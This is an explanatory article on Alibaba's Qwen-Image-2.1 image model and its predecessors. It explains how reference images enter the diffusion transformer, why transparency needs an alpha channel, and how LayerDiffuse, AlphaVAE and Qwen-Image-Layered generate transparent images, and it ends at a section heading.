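# Qwen-Image-2.1: editing with up to ten reference images and generating transparent images

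## How image models use reference pictures and transparency

Qwen-Image-2.1 is a model that generates and edits images. The Qwen team at the Chinese technology company Alibaba released it in September 2026 with open weights, so anyone may download the model's parameters, but commercial use requires a separate licence. gen-ai.news reported the release on 20 September in *Alibaba's open-weight Qwen-Image-2.1 claims to beat closed models* (2026). The component that produces the picture has 7 billion parameters and can output images at 2K resolution, roughly 2,000 pixels on a side, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026).

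Along with a written instruction, the model accepts up to ten reference images, which are pictures whose content the output should draw on. It can also generate and edit images with a transparency channel, so that a user can place a logo or a cut-out figure directly on another background. A clothing shop could supply photographs of a jacket, a person and a street and ask for an advertisement, then ask for the jacket alone on a transparent background. The model handles both requests with the same components it uses for ordinary text-to-image requests, plus some additions.

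### From noise to picture

Qwen-Image-2.1 uses three neural networks: a text encoder, a diffusion transformer and a variational autoencoder (VAE). They come as separate files, so anyone who downloads Unsloth's *Qwen-Image-2.1-GGUF*, a compressed version of the diffusion transformer, also needs the VAE and the text encoder to generate images. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) explains how the parts fit together in an earlier version.

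Computing with raw pixels is slow, so the VAE's encoder compresses an image into a smaller grid of numbers called the latent. Its decoder turns a latent back into pixels. In Qwen-Image-2.0, the VAE shrinks each side of the picture by a factor of 16 and stores 64 numbers at each grid position. A 2,048 by 2,048 pixel picture, with three colour values per pixel, holds about 12.6 million numbers. Its latent is a 128 by 128 grid and holds about 1.05 million, a twelfth as many.

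The text encoder splits the instruction into tokens, the units a transformer processes, and computes a list of numbers for each token that reflects its meaning in context. Qwen-Image-2.0 and Qwen-Image-2.1 both use Qwen3-VL, a language model that also accepts images, as their encoder. For Qwen-Image-2.0, the team kept the encoder's weights frozen while training the rest of the model.

The diffusion transformer then makes the picture, working entirely on latents. Its training starts from finished images. Take the latent *x* of a real picture, draw random noise *ξ* of the same size, and mix them in some proportion *t* between 0 and 1:

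*x*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*x* + *tξ*

At *t* = 0 the mixture is the clean picture, and at *t* = 1 it is pure noise. Models of this kind are usually trained with flow matching. The network receives the mixture, the value of *t* and the encoded instruction, and learns to predict *ξ* − *x*, the direction from the picture to the noise. To generate a picture, the program fills a latent with random numbers, then repeatedly runs the transformer and moves the latent a short way against the predicted direction. Each pass is called a denoising step.

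A single large step would produce a blur, because when the latent is pure noise, many different pictures fit the instruction and the best prediction is roughly their average. Small steps let the latent settle on a rough layout, and later predictions can then add edges and textures that agree with it. Qwen-Image-2.1 takes 40 steps by default. In *Alibaba Qwen Releases Qwen-Image-2.1-Turbo* (2026), gen-ai.news describes a faster version, released in October 2026, that takes 8. Its makers trained it to reproduce in few steps what a slower teacher model does in many. The transformer has 7 billion parameters in both versions, so the number of steps has a large effect on the waiting time.

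The VAE decoder runs once, after the last step, to convert the latent into pixels. If the user supplied only text, the VAE's encoder is not used.

### How a reference image enters

Even a long description of a particular jacket leaves details such as the stitching and the exact shade of green unspecified, and the model fills them in with something typical. A reference image supplies those details, provided that the diffusion transformer can use it while generating the new picture.

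Multi-reference editing produces one output image from an instruction and two or more reference images. Qwen's sample code for Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, an editing model from September 2025, gives an example. It passes the model two images and a sentence asking for a magician bear on the left and an alchemist bear on the right, facing each other in a park square. The program returns one new picture after 40 steps.

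Inside Qwen-Image-2.0, a reference image takes two routes. Qwen3-VL processes it together with the instruction, so the numbers that come out for the word "jacket" can already reflect which picture contains the jacket. The VAE encoder also compresses the same image into a latent. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* has a compact formula for what follows. Qwen3-VL produces one set of representations for the images and another, *h*ᵧ, for the text; the system throws away the image set, puts the VAE latents *E*ₓ in its place, and joins the two end to end:

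*h* = Concat(*E*ₓ, *h*ᵧ)

The swap makes sense because a vision-language model's internal representation works well for answering questions about an image but much less well for redrawing it, whereas a VAE latent contains nearly everything needed to rebuild the pixels.

The transformer cannot recover from the latent any detail that the VAE loses from a reference image. The Qwen team measured this loss with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a score in decibels that rises as the rebuilt image gets closer to the original. On text-heavy images, the VAE of Qwen-Image-2.0 scored 32.8, while the best of the other networks that compress by a factor of 16 per side reached 29.6. The VAE of the first Qwen-Image, which compressed by only 8 per side, scored 36.6. That 3.8-decibel gap between the two Qwen networks means the newer one had about 2.4 times as much squared error. On ordinary photographs, the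 two tied. The fine print on a product label is therefore more at risk than the shape of the product.

Once the reference latents are in the sequence, the transformer treats small patches of them as tokens, alongside the text tokens and the tokens of the picture under construction. Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens. For every token *i* the network computes three lists of numbers: a query *q*ᵢ, a key *k*ᵢ and a value *v*ᵢ. It compares the query of one token with the keys of all the tokens, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the values:

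*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ·*k*ₘ / √*d*),  output for token *i* = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ

Here *d* is the length of each query and key list. Suppose token *i* lies where the new picture will have a sleeve. If its query matches the keys of the patches that show the sleeve in the reference photograph, those patches get most of the weight, and their values contribute most to that part of the new picture. The transformer repeats this in successive layers and at every denoising step.

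Attention on its own ignores the order and location of tokens, so the network also needs position information to distinguish a patch in the top left of a picture from one in the bottom right. Qwen-Image-2.0 uses a scheme called MSRoPE that covers text and image tokens together. With several reference images, the position information must also distinguish each image's tokens from the others, or an instruction such as "the hat from image 3" won't work.

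The model uses the values from attention to predict a new image rather than copying pixels from the references. The jacket can therefore appear from a new angle and under different light, but a button can also go missing or a face can start to look like someone else's. How closely the output matches its references depends on training. For Qwen-Image-2.0, the team assembled examples with several input images, including merged compositions and style transfers from one image to another. In a later stage of training, the team rewarded edits that left the rest of the source image unchanged.

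Each added reference makes the sequence longer. In attention, a sequence of *n* tokens has *n*² pairs of query and key, so doubling the length quadruples the comparisons. The worked example in the table assumes the 16-fold compression of Qwen-Image-2.0, one token per latent position, 1,000 tokens of text, an output of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, and attention between all tokens.

| Reference images | Tokens in the sequence | Query–key pairs, relative to no references |
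|---|---|---|
| None | 17,384 | 1 |
| 1 at 2,048 × 2,048 | 33,768 | 3.8 |
| 3 at 2,048 × 2,048 | 66,536 | 14.6 |
| 10 at 2,048 × 2,048 | 181,224 | 109 |
| 10 at 1,024 × 1,024 | 58,344 | 11.3 |

Besides attention, a transformer has layers that process each token separately. Their computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, about tenfold for ten full-size references. The total increase is between this and the increase for attention, and it applies to all 40 denoising steps. Shrinking the references first greatly reduces the computation, as the last row shows, but loses fine detail. Developers can also use an attention mask to restrict which tokens attend to which, or store the references' keys and values in a KV cache so that the network doesn't have to recompute them at each step.

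A longer input can also make it harder for the model to pick out the right details. Attention weights add up to 1 however many tokens there are, so with ten reference images, the relevant patch of one image has to stand out among the patches of all ten. A model may accept ten images and still mix up two similar faces among them. The input limit is only the number of images the software accepts, so finding out how many the model uses faithfully requires testing its outputs.

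### What transparency is

An ordinary digital image stores three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and none for transparency. *Qwen-Image-Layered* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such images, which fuse everything onto one canvas, with professional design files, which keep objects on separate layers that a designer can move or recolour one at a time. Stacking layers requires a record of where each one lets the layer below show through.

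That record is the alpha channel, a fourth number per pixel that gives its opacity. At α = 1 the pixel hides whatever is behind it, and at α = 0 it is invisible. An image with all four channels is an RGBA image, usually a PNG file. To display one over a background, software computes each colour channel as

*C* = α*F* + (1 − α)*B*

where *F* is the foreground colour stored in the file, *B* is the colour of the background at that point, and *C* is what appears on the screen.

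A pixel of tinted red glass might have the colour (200, 40, 40), on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and an alpha of 0.25. Over white, its red channel becomes 0.25 × 200 + 0.75 × 255 = 241.25. Green and blue each become 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 255 = 201.25. The screen shows about (241, 201, 201), a pale pink. Over black, the same pixel gives (50, 10, 10), a very dark red. The colour of real glass also depends on what is behind it, as do the colours of smoke, shadows and the edges of hair, where a single pixel covers part of a strand and part of the background.

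Suppose a model produces the glass on a white background and saves only the three colour channels. The file stores the glass as (241, 201, 201), a pale pink that stays the same on any background. If the designer places the image on a black poster, the glass is still pale pink and sits inside a white rectangle. Deleting the pure white pixels removes the rectangle but not the white mixed into the pink. Around a person's hair, the same leftover white forms a visible halo.

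The flattened file also doesn't contain enough information to recover the object's original colour and transparency with certainty. An opaque pink object would also have produced (241, 201, 201), and so would a half-transparent one with the colour (227, 147, 147), allowing for rounding. Even when the background is known to be white, there are three equations, one per colour channel, and four unknowns: the three values of *F* and α. Matting, which means estimating an alpha channel for an existing ordinary image, therefore requires guessing what the object probably is.

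A painted checkerboard causes more confusion than a plain white background because it looks like real transparency. Image editors display a grey and white checkerboard behind transparent areas to show where the picture is empty, but the squares are not in the file. A model that outputs only red, green and blue cannot leave a pixel empty, so when a user asks for a transparent background, the closest it can come is to paint the squares as opaque pixels, which cover whatever lies beneath them. A .png extension does not guarantee transparency, since a PNG may lack an alpha channel or have one that equals 1 everywhere. Users can check reliably by reading the alpha values or placing the image over a strong colour.

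To output real transparency, a model has to preserve the alpha channel through its VAE, but an ordinary VAE takes in and returns only three channels. One solution, used in the transparent video project *Wan-Alpha*, is a VAE that encodes the alpha channel into the same latent space as the colours, so that the diffusion model learns both together. A model has native transparency when it outputs the alpha channel itself, without a separate background-removal tool. TechNode reports that Qwen-Image-2.1 has native transparency.

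Editing has the same problem at the input. Qwen's sample code for its first editing model, from August 2025, converts the user's picture to RGB before passing it to the model. The conversion discards any alpha channel, so a transparent logo loses its transparency before the first denoising step. To edit transparent images, a model needs both an encoder and a decoder that handle the alpha channel.

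## Reference editing in the Qwen-Image series, August 2025 to August 2026

Qwen released Qwen-Image, a text-to-image model, on 4 August 2025. Two weeks later it released its first image editor, Qwen-Image-Edit, which takes one picture at a time and an instruction for changing it. Later versions accepted up to three pictures, and three was still the maximum in Qwen-Image-2.0, which Alibaba announced in February 2026.

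| Model | Released | Diffusion transformer | Input images | Weights available by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit | August 2025 | 20 billion parameters | 1 | Yes |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2509 | September 2025 | 20 billion | Several, best with 1 to 3 | Yes |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | Late 2025 | 20 billion | Usually 2 or 3 | Yes |
| Qwen-Image-2.0 | February 2026 | 7 billion | 1 to 3 | No |

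### Two encodings of one picture

Qwen-Image-Edit encodes the input picture twice, once for its meaning and once for its appearance. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes both routes.

On the meaning route, the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL converts the picture into tokens, which go in front of the user's instruction. The model also receives a fixed prompt to describe the picture's key features, such as colour, shape and texture, and then explain how the instruction should alter them. It never writes this description out. The system passes the numbers from the model's last layer, for both picture and text tokens, to the diffusion transformer. The transformer has one stream of layers for these tokens and another for image latents, and the two streams exchange information through attention.

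On the appearance route, the system joins the input image's VAE latent end to end with the noisy latent of the new image and feeds both into the image stream. Each token in that stream covers 16 by 16 pixels, so a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel input adds 4,096 tokens.

Qwen's sample code asks the model to turn a rabbit purple, an edit that shows why it needs both the output of Qwen2.5-VL and the VAE latent. With only the Qwen2.5-VL output, the transformer could draw a purple rabbit in a similar setting, but probably not the same rabbit. The VAE latent holds the fur, ears and grass in nearly full detail, but doesn't mark which patches belong to the rabbit. The Qwen team observed in its experiments that Qwen2.5-VL's image tokens improved instruction following and that the VAE latent helped preserve the input's details and structure, but it reports no scores for either effect.

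The transformer also has to distinguish the input picture from the output. Its position scheme gives each image token a row and a column, so the top-left patches of the two pictures would have the same position. The team therefore added a third coordinate, called the frame, with a different value for each picture. Corresponding patches still share a row and a column, which probably makes it easier to keep a background in place. The frame coordinate can take more than two values, so the design already had room for more input pictures.

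The team trained the model on a mix of text-to-image, editing and reconstruction examples. In reconstruction, the model reproduces the picture it receives, which helps align the representations of Qwen2.5-VL and the diffusion transformer. The team also treated tasks such as drawing an object from a new viewpoint as editing. Drawing new viewpoints matters for reference images because a jacket photographed from the front may have to appear from the side.

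On 19 August, a day after publishing the weights, Qwen warned that the model was performing below expectations and asked users to update diffusers, the open-source library that runs it. Qwen expected the update to help most with preserving identity and following instructions. It also strongly recommended having a language model rewrite each editing instruction first, because results could be unstable without this.

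### From one picture to three

On 22 September 2025 Qwen released Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, its first editing model to accept several input images. It kept the architecture of the August model, and Qwen says only that it trained the model further "via image concatenation". The sample code passes the images as a list of separate files. This fits the simplest reading, which is that each image gets its own latent and the system appends these latents to the sequence one after another.

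Qwen demonstrated pairings of two people, a person with a product, and a person with a scene. It also showed examples with three inputs. It said the model worked best with one to three inputs, but did not mention a hard cap in the announcement.

Besides photographs, the model accepts keypoint maps (which mark the positions of a body's joints), depth maps, edge maps and sketches. Someone could supply a portrait and a keypoint map and ask for the same person in the new pose. The model then takes the face and clothes from the portrait and only the pose from the map. Earlier image models usually needed a separate add-on network, such as ControlNet, to follow such maps.

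The next version, Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, mainly improved consistency. According to Qwen, the September model's gains had been in edits of a single subject. The new model could merge separate photographs of two people into a coherent group picture, which is harder than placing one person in a new scene because the model has to keep the two faces distinct while giving both people the same lighting and perspective. Qwen also reported less image drift, meaning fewer unrequested changes to the picture. Qwen built several popular LoRAs into the model. These are small sets of additional weights that users had trained for effects such as relighting a scene or changing the viewpoint. The sample code still used two input pictures and the same software pipeline.

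Outside tests found a modest improvement. *Evaluation-Verification Reward for Consistent Multi-Reference Image Editing* (2026) compares the two versions on six measures of multi-reference editing. The later model scored higher on four, lower on one and the same on one, and its largest gain was from 3.35 to 3.66. The Qwen models often lost fine textures such as logos and the contents of screens. They also sometimes scored well on preserving a scene because they had copied the scene picture without making the edit. The researchers were promoting their own retrained version of Qwen-Image-Edit, so they had a reason to look for faults in the original, but lost logos are a serious defect in a tool for product advertising.

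*From Evaluation to Evolution*, a benchmark study from October 2026, found a larger gap. For edits with several input images, Edit-2511 received overall scores between 2.70 and 3.05 in five categories (portraits, products, scenes, pets and photographic style), while OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 scored between 3.98 and 4.28. Edit-2511 did worst on text editing, at 2.30, and second worst on products, although Qwen had promoted the "person and product" combination from the start.

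### A criticism of small, fixed limits

*UniRef-Image-Edit* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Tsinghua University, the video company Kuaishou and other institutions, criticized open models for usually assuming a small, fixed number of reference images or needing changes to their architecture to take more. It gave Edit-2511 as an example, describing it as typically limited to two or three. It also criticized the developers of the leading models, including Qwen, for not disclosing how they trained those models to combine images.

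Their own system starts from Qwen-Image-Edit, the single-image model of August 2025, and keeps both encodings of the input. The latents of all *K* references follow the noisy latent *z*ₜ of the new picture in one sequence:

*Z* = [*z*ₜ; *φ*(*z*₁); *φ*(*z*₂); …; *φ*(*z*ₖ)]

Here *z*₁ to *z*ₖ are the VAE latents of the references, and *φ* cuts each one into patches and records its shape. Every token can attend to every other. After each pass, the system keeps only the predictions for the positions of *z*ₜ, because the references don't need denoising.

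Wei and colleagues gave all the references a shared pixel budget during training so that the sequence would not grow with each added picture. The budget rose from 1,024² pixels to 1,536² and then to 2,048². If *K* square references of equal size share a budget of *B*² pixels, each has a side of *B*/√*K*. At the largest budget, a single reference can measure 2,048 pixels on a side, three about 1,180 each, and ten about 650 each. At 16 by 16 pixels per token, the references together take up at most 16,384 tokens. This avoids the steep growth in computation that ten full-size references would cause, but it sacrifices fine detail.

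The team then trained all of the model's parameters on 1.8 million examples, of which about 1 million were synthetic. For a further stage of reinforcement learning, the model produced a group of pictures for each request, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash graded them on three points: whether the result used the required elements from every reference, whether faces and objects kept their features, and whether the picture looked natural. The algorithm compares each picture's total reward *R*ᵢ with the rest of its group:

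*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean(*R*)) / std(*R*)

A picture with a positive *A*ᵢ scored above the group's average, and training makes the model more likely to produce similar pictures. This stage addresses conflicts between references, as when a user wants the face from one picture in the style of another. The researchers argue that supervised training alone may leave the model poor at balancing such demands.

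Wei and colleagues report state-of-the-art results on benchmarks of multi-image composition, but their training data depended heavily on closed models. In the 40,000-example dataset they built for public release, Google's Nano Banana Pro generated the target images of people with objects, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.0 generated those of several people together. A model trained to match such images will tend to learn their mistakes too.

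Their work also undercuts part of their criticism. They went beyond three references using Qwen's own transformer, and they joined the latents in the same way as Qwen had for a single input. They added a rule for resizing the references, suitable training examples and a reward for using every picture. The limit of two or three references in Qwen's editors therefore seems to have come mostly from training and compute limits, and a later Qwen model could raise it without changing the basic design.

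### Generation and editing in one model

Alibaba announced Qwen-Image-2.0 on 10 February 2026, according to the model profile *qwen image 2.0*, and published the technical report in May. Until then, users needed one Qwen model to create pictures and another to edit them. The new model did both with 7 billion parameters in its diffusion transformer, about a third of the earlier 20 billion. The Qwen team attributed the smaller size to months of work merging two lines of development, according to a launch article in The Decoder, a technology news site.

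Qwen-Image-Edit gave the transformer both the encoder's picture tokens and the VAE latent for each input picture. Qwen-Image-2.0 drops the picture tokens, so each reference appears in the transformer's sequence once instead of twice. The team says the architecture naturally supports several images interleaved with text.

According to the *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*, training began with text-to-image data alone at a resolution of 256 pixels, then added editing data at the same resolution before moving up to 512, 1,024 and 2,048. Editing data made up 10 per cent of the total during the 700,000 steps of pre-training. Its share rose to 30 per cent for the next 250,000 steps and stayed there for a final 10,000 steps on carefully selected pictures.

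The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using two rewards for editing. One measured whether the model had made the requested change, and the other whether the unmodified regions kept their identity and structure. The second reward suits a user who wants to change only the hat in a photograph. It is less suited to a new scene made from three references, where there may be no source picture to preserve. Unlike Wei and colleagues, the team lists no reward specifically for including every reference in the result.

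The team also built a system that collects failures from tests and users and sorts them by cause. If the model had seen too few examples of some kind of edit, the system searched for similar instructions and pictures to add to the training data. If the model could make the edit but misread the request, the team improved the prompt enhancer, a separate 9-billion-parameter language model that rewrites instructions. For text-to-image requests, the enhancer adds detail about lighting, layout and style. For editing, the team trained it with concise instructions because the input picture already supplies most of the context.

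The human evaluations of editing came largely from Alibaba's own platform, AI Arena. Evaluators there choose the better of two anonymous pictures made from the same request, and a chess-style rating system turns their votes into a ranking. In February 2026 Qwen-Image-2.0 ranked second for editing, behind Nano Banana Pro and ahead of Seedream 4.5, according to The Decoder. Blind voting reduces brand bias, but Alibaba runs the platform and selects what it tests. The editing rank also combines small changes to one photograph with compositions from several. The technical report claims substantial improvements over earlier Qwen models in both generation and editing. The model's best-known independent result, ninth place worldwide on LMArena in April 2026, is for text-to-image generation.

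In one test of editing with several pictures, the team asked for a carrot and a tissue to be placed in front of a cat from one picture and a hat to be added from another, with the cat's expression and posture unchanged. Edit-2511 changed the colour and pattern of the cat's fur, while Qwen-Image-2.0 kept the cat recognisable and followed the instruction. In another test, the team asked for an outdoor scene in Switzerland with an artist painting the person from an input photograph. Edit-2511 left that person out. The team chose these examples, so they illustrate the kind of error that the new model can avoid, but not how often it does so.

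Qwen-Image-2.0 did not raise the maximum number of input images. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-Image Edit API reference* specifies one to three images per request and lists a version of the model dated 22 June 2026, so the limit still applied that summer. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen* (2026), documentation from 3 March, gives the same limit and includes an example request with three images: a girl, a black dress for her to wear, and a sitting pose. The instruction refers to the images by their order in the request, and the last image also determines the output's default aspect ratio.

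### Closed weights and the wait for version 2.1

At launch, access to Qwen-Image-2.0 was limited to an invitation-only test on Alibaba Cloud and a free demo on the Qwen Chat website. Many people who run models on their own computers expected the weights to follow. The Decoder said they hoped for a repeat of the first Qwen-Image, whose weights it said had come out about a month after launch. The gap was actually shorter, as Qwen dates the announcement and the weights to the same day, 4 August 2025. The first Qwen-Image and its editing versions had the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

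The smaller size made the weights of version 2.0 especially attractive. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the 20-billion-parameter transformer takes up 40 gigabytes, too much for an ordinary consumer graphics card without compression. The 7-billion-parameter transformer takes up 14 gigabytes and fits on many high-end cards, although the text encoder needs memory too.

By summer 2026 Qwen had still not released the weights. *Qwen Image 3.0* dates the release of Qwen-Image-3.0 to 21 July. Qwen withheld that model's weights too. Version 3.0 mainly improved dense text and page layout, and it accepted instructions of up to roughly 4,500 tokens, compared with about 1,000 in version 2.0.

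People who wanted to run a Qwen editor themselves therefore still depended on Edit-2511, which had 20 billion parameters and accepted two or three reference images. After two closed releases, they had reason to doubt that Qwen would publish the weights of another leading image model. Qwen-Image-2.1, released with weights in September, had 7 billion parameters and accepted up to ten references. It did not return to the Apache 2.0 licence, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Modell-News*, treated that loss as more important than any benchmark score.

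## Transparent image generation before September 2026

The older way to make a transparent image is to generate an ordinary one and then remove the background by matting. In 2024, researchers showed that an existing generator could learn to output the alpha channel directly. Qwen published its first open model for transparent images, Qwen-Image-Layered, in December 2025, but it specialised in splitting finished images into layers.

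### Removing the background afterwards

A matting program has to work backwards from the finished colour *C* of each pixel, using the compositing formula to find the object's own colour *F* and its opacity α. As the tinted glass example showed, a pixel's three equations are not enough to determine these four unknowns, even when the background colour *B* is known. If *B* is also unknown, its three components bring the number of unknowns to seven.

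For any opacity the program cares to assume, it can solve for the object's colour:

*F* = (*C* − (1 − α)*B*) / α

For the pale pink that the glass produced over white, every α from about 0.21 to 1 gives a valid colour. If the background is unknown, α could even be 0, because the pixel might show only a pink wall.

A second picture of the same object on a different background would make it possible to calculate α. Suppose the red channel of a piece of glass measures 241.25 over white and 50 over black. Subtracting one compositing equation from the other removes *F* and leaves 191.25 = (1 − α) × 255, so α is 0.25. A photographer can take two such pictures of a glass on a table, but an image generator asked for the same glass twice will usually draw two slightly different ones.

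Matting programs therefore need information that the image doesn't contain. Some require the user to supply a trimap, a rough map that marks the areas certainly in the object, the areas certainly in the background, and the uncertain strip between them. Others are neural networks that have learned from examples what the edges of people, animals and objects tend to look like. An opaque mug is easy to matte because nearly all its pixels have an α of 1. Glass, smoke and hair are harder because they have far more mixed pixels.

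In *Transparent Image Layer Diffusion using Latent Transparency*, Zhang and Agrawala (2024) tried three matting programs on difficult scenes, including a fire in a forest and a white fox in snow. The programs had trouble with the flames, white fur on white, and separating shadows. The researchers consider it nearly impossible to separate fire or a shadow from a complicated background once the two have blended.

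Even a correct alpha channel can leave a coloured fringe. If a brown hair with the colour (80, 50, 30) covers half of a pixel in front of a green wall, (0, 200, 0), the pixel becomes (40, 125, 15). If the program finds the right α of 0.5 but keeps the mixed colour, the pixel becomes (148, 190, 135) over white, a pale green. The correct result is (168, 153, 143), a greyish beige. To avoid the fringe, the program has to estimate *F* as well as α.

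Matting also recovers only what is visible. If a person stands in front of a chair, cutting out the chair leaves a person-shaped hole in it. *AlphaAnything* (Wang, Xu et al., 2026) lists this as one of the main differences between matting and generating a transparent object directly.

### LayerDiffuse: transparency hidden in the latent

Zhang and Agrawala's method, which later papers call LayerDiffuse, lets an existing image generator produce transparent images. They applied it to Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), an open image model from 2023. They saw two obstacles to training a transparent generator. The largest open datasets of transparent images often held fewer than 50,000 examples, while datasets of ordinary captioned images held billions. Latent diffusion models are also sensitive to changes in their latents, so encoding images differently can ruin what a model has learned.

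LayerDiffuse keeps SDXL's VAE frozen and trains a second encoder and decoder beside it. The original encoder, Enc, receives the object's colours multiplied by their opacity, which look like an ordinary picture on a plain background. The new encoder, Enc′, receives the colours and the alpha channel separately and computes a small offset. The two results add up to an adjusted latent:

*x*ₐ = Enc(α*F*) + Enc′(*F*, α)

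For decoding, the original decoder first turns *x*ₐ into an ordinary picture. The new decoder, Dec′, then uses both this picture and the latent to recover colour and opacity:

(*F̂*, α̂) = Dec′(Dec(*x*ₐ), *x*ₐ)

One part of the training loss measures how well *F̂* and α̂ match the originals. A second measures how far Dec(*x*ₐ) has moved from α*F*. If the frozen decoder can still produce the right picture after the offset is added, the latent has probably stayed close to those SDXL was trained on. A third part, with a weight of only 0.01, comes from a network trained to distinguish real images from reconstructions. The approach relies on neural networks being able to hide information in very small changes.

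A fully transparent pixel has no visible colour, but the file must still store a colour value for it. Zhang and Agrawala filled these areas by repeatedly blurring the neighbouring colours outwards. Without this padding, an arbitrary colour next to the object could create an artificial edge that the network would learn. After training the new encoder and decoder, they fine-tuned SDXL on the adjusted latents, so that it learned to generate the hidden offset along with the picture.

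They also tested two simpler designs. In one, they encoded the alpha channel as a separate image and gave the diffusion network extra channels for it, which severely reduced picture quality. In the other, they added a fourth channel to the VAE itself. Training became unstable and sometimes collapsed, which they blamed on the latents changing too much.

The training data began with 20,000 transparent images from five stock-image sites. In each round, they trained the model, generated 10,000 samples, picked 1,000 good ones by hand and added them to the dataset. After 25 rounds they had 45,000 images. The share of samples with obvious faults, such as opaque glass or an empty picture, fell from 61 per cent before the first round to 5 per cent after the twentieth. They then generated 5 million more samples and filtered them automatically to reach a final dataset of about 1 million. Most of the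 training data came from the model itself, which made the data cheap but may have reinforced errors that the filter missed.

In the user study, 14 people compared LayerDiffuse with two systems that generated a picture in SDXL and then applied automatic matting. They preferred LayerDiffuse in 97.1 per cent of cases and the two alternatives in 2.1 and 0.8 per cent. This margin is too large to be explained by the small number of participants. In a separate comparison with search results from Adobe Stock, a commercial image library, they preferred LayerDiffuse in 45.3 per cent of cases. However, participants chose the element they liked best, so their choices depended on the drawing as well as the cut-out. The study also did not include matting with a hand-drawn trimap.

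Alfie, another method from 2024, required no training. It obtains an object's outline from the attention inside an existing diffusion model. According to the survey of earlier work in *Wan-Alpha++* (2026), a paper on transparent video effects, Alfie mainly produces transparent backgrounds and has trouble with semi-transparent material.

### A VAE with four channels

Zhang and Agrawala had tried adding a fourth channel to the VAE without success, but Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) made it work in *AlphaVAE*. They only had to change the shape of the encoder's first layer and the decoder's last layer. They copied the existing weights for red, green and blue, set the new alpha weights to 0, and set the decoder's constant term for alpha to 1. At the start of training, the network therefore ignored the input's alpha channel and made every output opaque. It otherwise behaved exactly like the original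 VAE, so it could learn transparency gradually.

The team compared images after placing them over a background, because the stored colour of an invisible pixel should not count as an error. If *P* is the error in α*F*, *D* is the error in α, and *b* is a random background colour, the average squared error is

E‖*P* − *Db*‖² = ‖*P*‖² − 2*D*⟨E[*b*], *P*⟩ + *D*²E‖*b*‖²

The formula needs only the averages of the background colour and of its square, so the team did not have to try thousands of backgrounds. They estimated both averages from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Another part of the loss kept the new latents close to those of the original VAE, which was also the aim of LayerDiffuse's rule about harmless offsets.

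The dataset came from the older field of matting, where researchers had already published photographs of people, animals and glass objects with carefully made alpha channels. Combining each photograph with its alpha channel gives an RGBA image. Ten such collections yielded 8,124 images, with 7,722 used for training and 402 for a test set called ALPHA. The benchmark scores a result by placing it over nine plain colours in turn, applying ordinary image-quality measures and averaging the scores.

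On AIM-500, a matting dataset that the team did not use in training, LayerDiffuse's reconstructions had a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 32.1 decibels. AlphaVAE scored 36.9 when built on the VAE of FLUX.1, a newer open image model, which gives the paper's headline gain of 4.9 decibels. It scored 35.7 when built on SDXL's VAE, like LayerDiffuse, so about a quarter of the headline gain came with the change of base model. The SDXL version was slightly worse than LayerDiffuse on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference (0.0495 against 0.0418; lower is better). Still, its gain of 3.7 decibels means less than half the squared error, and the team achieved it with under 1 per cent as many training images as LayerDiffuse.

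Generated pictures improved less, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images (lower is better). The team's model scored 74.1 on the ALPHA test set, against 80.3 for LayerDiffuse, and 155.7 on AIM-500, against 160.3. Without the term that kept the latents close to the original, its AIM-500 score was 161.5, slightly worse than LayerDiffuse's. Zhang and Agrawala were therefore right to worry about shifting latents, though their conclusion about four-channel VAEs was too pessimistic.

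### Qwen-Image-Layered

Qwen-Image-Layered splits a picture into RGBA layers. A poster might become a background, a person, a logo and a line of text. Qwen promoted it for moving, resizing and recolouring single elements. Moving a logo on its own layer leaves a face on another layer unchanged, whereas an editing model that redraws the whole picture can alter the face.

If the layers run from 1 at the back to *N* at the front, stacking them must reproduce the input. Starting from black, *C*₀ = 0, each layer covers what lies below it:

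*C*ᵢ = αᵢ*F*ᵢ + (1 − αᵢ)*C*ᵢ₋₁,  and *C*ₙ (with *n* = *N*) is the original picture

This problem is even less determined than matting, because four layers have 16 unknown values per pixel and the picture still gives only three equations. The model also has to generate whatever the front layers hide, such as the wall behind a person.

Earlier systems usually worked from front to back. *LayerD* (2025), for example, cuts out the topmost objects, fills the holes they leave, and repeats this on the result. A bad cut in the first round leaves traces that the next round treats as part of the picture. Qwen-Image-Layered produces all the layers together.

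Its VAE starts from Qwen-Image's VAE and follows the AlphaVAE recipe. It encodes each layer separately. Ordinary pictures are given an alpha of 1 everywhere, so the opaque input and the transparent layers share one latent space. An earlier decomposition system used separate VAEs for the two, so its diffusion model had to translate between two latent spaces.

The diffusion transformer receives the text, the clean latent of the input picture and one noisy latent per layer as a single sequence. Attention connects every layer with every other, so the model can, for example, avoid drawing the same hat on two of them. Each image token has a row, a column and a layer number, which is −1 for the input picture and counts up from 0 for the output layers. To produce more layers, the program adds noisy latents with higher numbers, without changing the network.

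Each layer makes the token sequence longer. Yin and colleagues' sample code generates four layers at a resolution of 640 pixels in 50 denoising steps. At 16 by 16 pixels per token, a square input image and its four layers make up 8,000 image tokens. With twenty layers, the most used in training, and a resolution of 1,024 pixels, the total would be about 86,000.

The user sets the number of layers in advance. ComfyUI Wiki's *Qwen-Image-Layered Released* (2025) gives examples with three and eight layers, and notes that the model can split any resulting layer again. The model is available under the Apache 2.0 licence.

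#### Layers from Photoshop files

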